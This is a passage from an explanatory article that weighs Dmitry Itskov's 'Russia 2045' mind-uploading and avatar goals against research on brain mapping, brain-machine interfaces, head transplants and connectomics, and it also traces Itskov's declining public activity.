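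Itskov acknowledged that without the technology he could be dead by 2050. Bolton reports that he was already planning his digital life, with several bodies on Earth and in space and his consciousness moving between them. But if a machine can only copy a mind, each new body would hold a separate copy of him.

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, said in the film that mapping the brain could help with uploading if the brain works like a computer. If it does, the mind depends on a pattern of signals that other hardware could also run. Yuste came close to accepting this view in 2014, when he told Popular Science that identity is "just neurons firing". He compared the brain's wiring to roads and its activity to traffic. A road map doesn't show where the cars are going, so an uploader would need to record activity as well as connections.

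The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986, but decades later they still could not predict all the worm's behaviour from the diagram.

Yuste also warned that understanding a brain is different from building one. The physical material might matter, or random events inside neurons might make a brain impossible to replicate. The first possibility is more serious. A computer can simulate random events, and although the simulated person would not then make exactly the same choices as the original, the original's future was not fixed either. But if living tissue does something essential that a program can't reproduce, no program could replicate the brain.

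Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University objected in the film that no machine could replicate a brain, and in Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* he said the brain "is not computable". He has himself worked for decades on connecting brains to machines.

In one of his group's experiments, published in 2013, rats learned to sense infrared light, which they can't normally see. The researchers trained the rats to get water by going to whichever of several ports was lit. They then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch from the whiskers. The electrodes delivered electrical pulses, which became more frequent as the rat turned towards an infrared source or came closer to it. At first the rats rubbed their faces, as if something had touched their whiskers. After about a month they swept their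 heads from side to side to find the source, then went to the right port. That part of the brain still responded to the whiskers.

The rat experiment shows that an adult brain can learn to use a new kind of signal while the area that receives it keeps its existing function. This makes uploading harder, because a static map of the brain's connections would leave out the rules by which they change. But it doesn't show that a computer could never follow those rules. Artificial neural networks also change their connections as they learn, and they can learn from unfamiliar sensors. If anything, the result is encouraging for Avatar A, which needs to send a robot's sensations back to its user.

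Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel made a separate argument for the stronger claim in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*. They argued that neurons generate electromagnetic fields which in turn affect the neurons, and that a digital computer cannot capture this continuous process. But engineers routinely simulate continuous processes such as airflow by calculating in small enough steps. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a mind, or how much error it could tolerate. Until someone does, the claim that a mind is not computable goes well beyond the evidence, as does Itskov's 100 per cent confidence.

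### An article in Vladivostok

Itskov's latest dated work is an article, *Социокультурные аспекты дискуссий о кибернетическом субстрате как этапе глобального проекта бессмертия*, which a university journal in Vladivostok received on 13 November 2017. The article is about the cultural background to arguments over "Russia 2045". Its Russian heading lists his affiliation as an autonomous non-profit organisation called "MIR 2045", while the English one lists "Strategic social initiative 'Russia 2045'". Russian law doesn't allow an autonomous non-profit to distribute profits to its founders, so MIR 2045 was not the 2013 investment company renamed.

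Itskov argues that critics reject the project mainly out of habit and cultural stereotype, and less because they doubt it is feasible. He answers them by presenting respected earlier thinkers as its forerunners. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Christian philosopher, thought that humanity could overcome death only by uniting, and took Christ's resurrection as an example to follow. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky thought life as eternal as the cosmos, and noted that people close to Buddhist thought would not see the question of a beginning as unavoidable.

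This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the wish for immortality alien to Russian culture, but it does not address the scientific doubts of Church, Yuste and Nicolelis. The six pages describe no experiments by the Initiative and give no deadlines, although Avatar A was due in three years.

Itskov also quotes a description of consciousness as largely "an illusory process" that takes place in language, communication and relations with the world as well as in the brain. He uses it to support the idea that a mind can run on other materials. But if part of the mind lies outside the brain, a perfect copy of the brain would not include that part.

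Other people have continued to discuss the project. *Этернальные коды* (Елхова, 2024), a philosophical article on "cybernetic immortality", discusses "Russia 2045" as an example. This is a sign of continuing interest in the idea, but it gives little indication of whether the organisation was still working.

### The 2020 deadline

Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington achieved Avatar A, on the loosest reading of that goal, in 2006, before the Initiative existed. A person wearing an electrode cap chose which object a small humanoid robot should pick up. The software detected the brain's response when the chosen object flashed on a screen, and the robot walked to the object and grasped it on its own.

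Brain implants gave finer control. In 2012 the BrainGate research group reported that two people with paralysis had moved robotic arms using electrodes in the brain, and one picked up a bottle of coffee and drank from it. In 2016 a team at the University of Pittsburgh added touch by stimulating a volunteer's brain when something pressed the robot's fingers. The team later found that with touch the volunteer needed about half as long to pick up and move objects.

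By the end of 2020, the main parts of Avatar A existed in laboratories, for a few volunteers with brain implants and usually for one arm. The Initiative had promised a whole humanlike body as popular as the car, which still does not exist in December 2026.

Reliability has improved more recently. The brain activity behind a movement shifts slightly from day to day, so a decoder that works well at first may work poorly within days. In 2025 Karunesh Ganguly's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a decoder that accounted for these shifts. A man paralysed by a stroke used it to control a robotic arm for seven months with only occasional adjustments. He could open a cabinet, take out a cup and hold it under a water dispenser. These abilities are useful at home but still far from living through a robot.

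American public agencies paid for much of this research. Nothing shows that the Initiative funded any of it.

### The 2025 deadline

Avatar B was further from being achieved. The Moscow Times described the 2025 goal in lenient terms, as only the "capability" to carry out the transplant, but nobody had even that capability by the end of 2025.

The closest work on sustaining a brain outside the body came from Yale in 2019. Starting four hours after death, researchers pumped a blood substitute through pigs' brains for six hours and restored some of the cells' functions. They saw no sign of the organised electrical activity associated with consciousness. The brains were also not connected to anything they could have sensed or controlled.

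Head transplants avoid some of these problems because the eyes, ears and mouth stay attached to the brain. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) covers these transplants. In 1970 the surgeon Robert White moved a monkey's head to another monkey's body. The monkey lived for several hours and could move its eyes and mouth, but it never controlled the new body because White had cut the spinal cord.

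The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero says surgeons can now reconnect a severed spinal cord, citing a 2026 experiment he published with surgeons in Moscow. They cut the spinal cords of three pigs halfway down the back and joined the ends with a surgical sealant. All three pigs stood again and walked unsteadily. But circuits in the spinal cord can produce some stepping without the brain, so walking alone doesn't prove that the brain's signals were getting through. The experiment also didn't test joining one animal's head to another's body. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation in Lausanne, told the magazine that no technology was capable of "such a crazy idea".

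Even a successful head transplant would fall short of Avatar B, because the new body would still be a human one.

Brain emulation, due by the next deadline of 2035, has made clearer progress. Koene's forecast that a fly project could start by 2018 has held up well. Researchers published images of a complete fly brain that year and its full wiring, about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. A simplified computer model built from the wiring correctly predicted which neurons would set off feeding movements. The model simulated how a fly's brain responds, but nobody tried to preserve what one particular fly had learned.

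In 2025 another consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard had told Popular Science in 2014 that a new microscope would image that volume in a couple of weeks. A human brain is about a million times larger, so at that rate one microscope would need about 38,000 years to image it, and someone would still have to trace the connections. Daily Maverick (2025) said a complete human map might be possible "in a few decades", which is too late for 2035, and added that even this map would not be enough.

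### How public Itskov has been

Between February 2012 and 17 June 2013, Itskov spoke or published at least eleven times, counting each press event once and only occasions that can be dated at least to the month. Four were in 2012: the Moscow congress in February, the interview with Danaylov on 7 March, the letter to billionaires and, according to an agenda from Институт философии РАН (the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences), a talk on 3 October to a seminar on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The other seven fell between March and June 2013: the lunch that Dillow attended, the letter to the UN, the interviews with Rubleva, Segal and Vice, the interview that Fight Aging! excerpted, and the New York congress.

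The count for the thirteen years since is three: the Komsomolskaya Pravda articles of August 2013, the BBC film with the interviews around it, and the Vladivostok article. Both totals probably miss some Russian interviews or small talks, but the later one would have to miss many to match the earlier one. The earlier total is high partly because Itskov was promoting a congress and looking for investors.

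No dated interview with Itskov, or talk or article by him, has turned up from 2018 to December 2026. The Initiative could still be working without publicity, so this is not evidence that it has closed. Itskov has not publicly explained why he is less visible. Danaylov had already called him "elusive" in March 2012, less than three weeks after the Moscow congress, and wondered whether he was camera-shy.
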